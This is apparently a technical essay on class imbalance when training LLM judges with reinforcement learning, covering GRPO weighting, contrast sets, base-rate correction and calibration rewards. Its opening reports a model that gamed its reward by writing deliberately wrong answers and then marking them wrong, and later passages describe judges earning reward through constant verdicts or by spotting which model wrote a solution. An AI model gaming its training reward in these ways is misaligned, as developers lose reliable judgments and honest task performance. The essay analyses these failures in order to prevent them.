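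When the model was trained only on critiques of its own fresh answers, it began to write wrong answers and mark them wrong, which is much easier than solving the problems. The paper describes this as deliberate, but only the critiques contributed to the updates, so the change in the answers must have come through the parameters that the two tasks share. Using a fixed set of answers prevented this problem. When solving was also rewarded, fresh answers worked better than fixed ones, and the jointly trained model reached 78.6% on critiques, compared with 73.8% for critique training alone on a fixed, balanced set.

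Frequency weights would have reduced the reward for this shortcut. Under the standard reward, a model that writes only wrong answers and always labels them "wrong" receives the full 0.7. Under the weighted reward, it receives 0.35, half of what a perfect judge receives on a mixture of right and wrong answers.

### Where the weight has to go

Under ordinary GRPO, standardization would cancel GC-RL's reward weights, which is why *RL Tango* and CAPO weight the advantages instead.

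According to the paper, however, GC-RL mixes answers and critiques in the same group before computing advantages. Suppose a group contains 100 critiques, ten of them about right solutions, and the model outputs "correct" at random half the time. With standard rewards, each right verdict gets +1 and each mistaken one gets −1. "Correct" is right five times and mistaken 45 times, so its advantages add up to −40 and training pushes the model towards "wrong". With weighted rewards, the five right verdicts get about +4.2 each and the 45 mistaken ones get about −0.47 each, so the totals cancel. The unequal-payoff experiment supports this reading, because GRPO with one group per solution would also have cancelled the difference between 0.6 and 0.8.

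Mixed groups have their own drawback, which is that they can reward a constant answer when it happens to be right. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with models that answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in. The models were trained on "contrast sets", which pair the same question with versions of a photograph that differ in one small object. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model that always answers "smartphone" is right on one of the three versions. If all the answers form one group, each correct "smartphone" gets an advantage of +1.41, although the model never looked at the object.

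Their method, CrossRPO, compares answers only within a version, so a model that always outputs "smartphone" gets zero advantage on every version. It then multiplies the advantages on each version by a weight that grows with accuracy on the other versions. Lin and colleagues divide every advantage in the batch by the same number, because dividing by each group's standard deviation would cancel that weight. The table gives the share of contrast sets on which each trained model got every version right.

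| Training | Whole sets right |
|---|---|
| GRPO, all versions in one group | 52.6% |
| GRPO, one group per version | 59.3% |
| CrossRPO without the weight | 58.7% |
| CrossRPO | 63.3% |

For a judge, a contrast set could pair a sound solution with a copy that contains one error. CrossRPO would neither reward nor penalize a judge for giving the same verdict on both, so a judge that had already stopped flagging errors would still need some other way to start again.

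### Choosing a method

Balancing labels has become routine. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang et al., 2025) balanced them before reinforcement learning so that its verifier of scientific answers would not rely on label frequencies. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li et al., 2026), which trained a model to judge solutions before training it to write them, sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Neither paper tested the effect of balancing. *LaSeR* (2025), which trains a model to score its own solutions, compared runs with and without class weights. The weights made the model's self-assessment less biased towards the more common class, and its reasoning accuracy stayed high.

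The main options differ in what they cost:

| Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Drop common cases | Discards 98% of the data at a base rate of 1% |
| Repeat rare cases | Adds no new examples, so the model may memorize the few it has |
| Create rare cases | Artificial errors may differ from real ones |
| Weight the rewards | GRPO cancels the weights unless a group mixes labels |
| Weight the advantages | A few cases dominate each update |

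At a base rate of 1%, a batch of 1,024 cases contains about ten events. Full weighting gives those ten as much influence as the other 1,014 together, so the update is about as noisy as one from 40 equally weighted cases. The number of events also varies by chance, from about four to 16 in most batches. Dropping common cases until the classes are equal makes the update even noisier, because it leaves only about 20 cases.

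A compromise is to keep several common cases for each rare one and use weights to correct the remaining imbalance. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied the problem for political scientists. Their data on pairs of countries included 303,814 observations, only 1,042 of them at war. They advise collecting every event but seldom more than two to five times as many non-events, since each further non-event adds little information. Keeping five non-events per war would use about 2% of that data set. In the weighted batch above, keeping five common cases per event would give about four fifths of the noise reduction from keeping them all.

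Smaller weights also reduce the noise, but leave some imbalance. At a base rate of 5%, common cases outnumber events by 19 to 1. If each case's weight is one over the square root of its class's frequency, an event counts √19, or about 4.4, times as much as a common case. The common cases together still have 19 ÷ 4.4, or about 4.4, times as much influence as the events. A flag therefore improves the weighted reward only if the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds 4.4, compared with 19 without weights and 1 with full weights. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts rare categories from patients' messages, softens its inverse-frequency weights differently, by replacing each category's count with an "effective number" that grows more slowly.

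Even when noise is no concern, the right balance depends on how probable an event must be before it is worth flagging. Elkan showed that if a learner flags cases at a probability of 50%, developers who want it to flag at a threshold t instead should multiply the number of common cases by t ÷ (1 − t). For a threshold of 10%, a developer with 100 events and 9,900 other cases should keep 1,100 of the others. An even split is right only if a case is worth flagging as soon as its probability exceeds the base rate, which is 1% in this example.

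The effect of weights can also fade. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting changed what deep networks learned early in training, but mattered less and less once the networks could separate the training classes. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same in networks trained to tell cats from dogs. As Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) point out in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, a network with no training error is optimal under any weights. Similarly, in GRPO, a judge that is right every time has advantages of zero, so weighting them changes nothing. Weights can still help prevent an early collapse, since they have most effect early in training, but they are an unreliable way to set how readily the finished judge flags.

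### Artificial errors and excess alarms

Weighting and repetition also multiply labelling mistakes, which can make flagging everything as profitable as perfect judgement, as in the earlier example.

Artificial errors make up for the shortage of real ones, but a judge trained on them may learn to detect something other than the error. King and Zeng give the example of researchers who compare liver cancer patients at a hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients also differ in having sought care and had the right tests, so a model may learn to recognize those differences. Similarly, if a developer takes flawed solutions from a weak model and sound ones from a strong model, a judge can earn full reward by recognizing which model wrote each solution. Lin and colleagues worried about traces of image editing, so they also photographed 78 contrast sets in which someone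 physically swapped the object between shots.

The best evidence on excess alarms comes from medicine. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant. In their data, 20% were. They compared a model trained on the original data with models trained after dropping benign cases, repeating malignant ones, or creating artificial malignant cases by interpolating between real ones.

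| Model | Cut-off | Cancers flagged | Benign tumours passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 50% | about 30% | 96% |
| Original data | 19% | 69–75% | 74–78% |
| Rebalanced data | 50% | 69–75% | 74–78% |

Lowering the cut-off had the same effect as rebalancing, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. But the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. For doctors with a treatment threshold of 30% risk or higher, following those models was worse than treating nobody, by a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against cancers caught. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* reviews similar studies in surgery and reports the same overestimation, although resampling improved how some algorithms ranked patients.

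Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that imbalance is not a problem in itself. Their case is strong for logistic regression but does not carry over fully to a judge trained on verdicts. A regression outputs a probability, so its users can change the cut-off later. A collapsed judge has no cut-off to change, and GRPO may give it no signal from which to recover. Rebalancing is therefore easier to justify during reinforcement learning, if someone corrects the result before use.

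### Correcting for the real base rate

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of an event are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. If only the base rate changes, from b in training to b′ in use, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so

odds in use = reported odds × [b′ ÷ (1 − b′)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]

Suppose a judge trained on equal numbers of events and non-events reports a 90% chance of an event, which is odds of 9 to 1. If events occur in 1% of real cases, the odds before judging are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so the judge should report 8.3%.

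| Reported after balanced training | Correct at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

Elkan proved this as a general theorem about changed base rates. King and Zeng apply it to logistic regression through prior correction, which subtracts a constant (here log 99, or about 4.6) from the model's intercept. Their alternative is to weight the sampled cases to match the real frequencies. Weighting works better when the regression has the wrong form, but is slightly less efficient when the form is right.

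Logit adjustment applies the correction in the other direction. Menon and colleagues train a classifier on the unbalanced data, then subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score for that class. This removes the advantage of common classes and minimizes the average error rate across classes, if the scores represent true probabilities. They also give a version that builds the same offset into the training loss. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that the classifier must be well calibrated on its training data, and notes that a developer can adjust the scores to the class frequencies expected in use instead of to equal ones.

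All these versions assume that events and non-events each look the same in training as in use. If a developer trains on crude artificial errors but the real ones are subtle, the likelihood ratio also changes, and adjusting for frequency cannot correct for that.

### Verdicts without a probability

The formula can't adjust the verdicts of a judge that writes only "correct" or "wrong". Developers can still calculate how often each verdict is right on average, such as the 13.9% chance of an event after an alarm from the earlier detector. But that figure is the same for every flag, so they can't tell which flags are most likely to be right.

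The probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer is an obvious substitute, but a poor one for this formula. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The calibration error was 0.36, because a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning and then assigns a probability near 1 to the words that follow. Although poorly calibrated, this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an ROC area of 0.72, so a developer could look for a useful cut-off by experiment.

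Another way to estimate a judge's probability is to sample many verdicts on each case and count the flags. At a base rate of 1%, a flag from a judge trained on balanced data is more likely right than wrong only if the judge's probability exceeds 99%, and distinguishing 98% from 99.5% would take hundreds of samples. An accuracy reward also trains the judge to give the likelier verdict every time, so its verdicts may be unanimous even when its evidence is weak.

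Damani and colleagues instead train the model to state its confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best q is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its confidence honestly. The logarithmic score lacks this property. Under it, a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0, while an honest answer with an even chance of being right averages about −0.19.

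On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.37 under an ordinary correctness reward to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. In mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. When models trained on HotpotQA were tested on other subjects, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the ordinary reward, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model.

A calibration reward still needs rebalancing, because it shares the Brier score's weakness with rare events. At a base rate of 1%, RLCR's formula would give 0.9801 for always answering "no event, 99% confident" and 0.9811 for using the earlier detector. With equal numbers of each class, a constant answer at 50% confidence would get 0.25 and the detector 0.77. The two methods work best together. A developer can train on balanced cases with a calibration reward, then convert the stated probabilities to the real base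 rate.

The conversion needs more precision than these experiments demonstrate. If a judge outputs 99% when the correct probability is 96%, correcting for a base rate of 1% gives 50% instead of 19.5%, and an average error of 0.03 allows many mistakes of that size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can add to these errors, as Bereket and Leskovec found with the logarithmic score. For classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the cut-off by experiment. For a rare event, that requires a test set with enough real events to measure recall and enough ordinary cases to measure a false alarm rate well below 1%.
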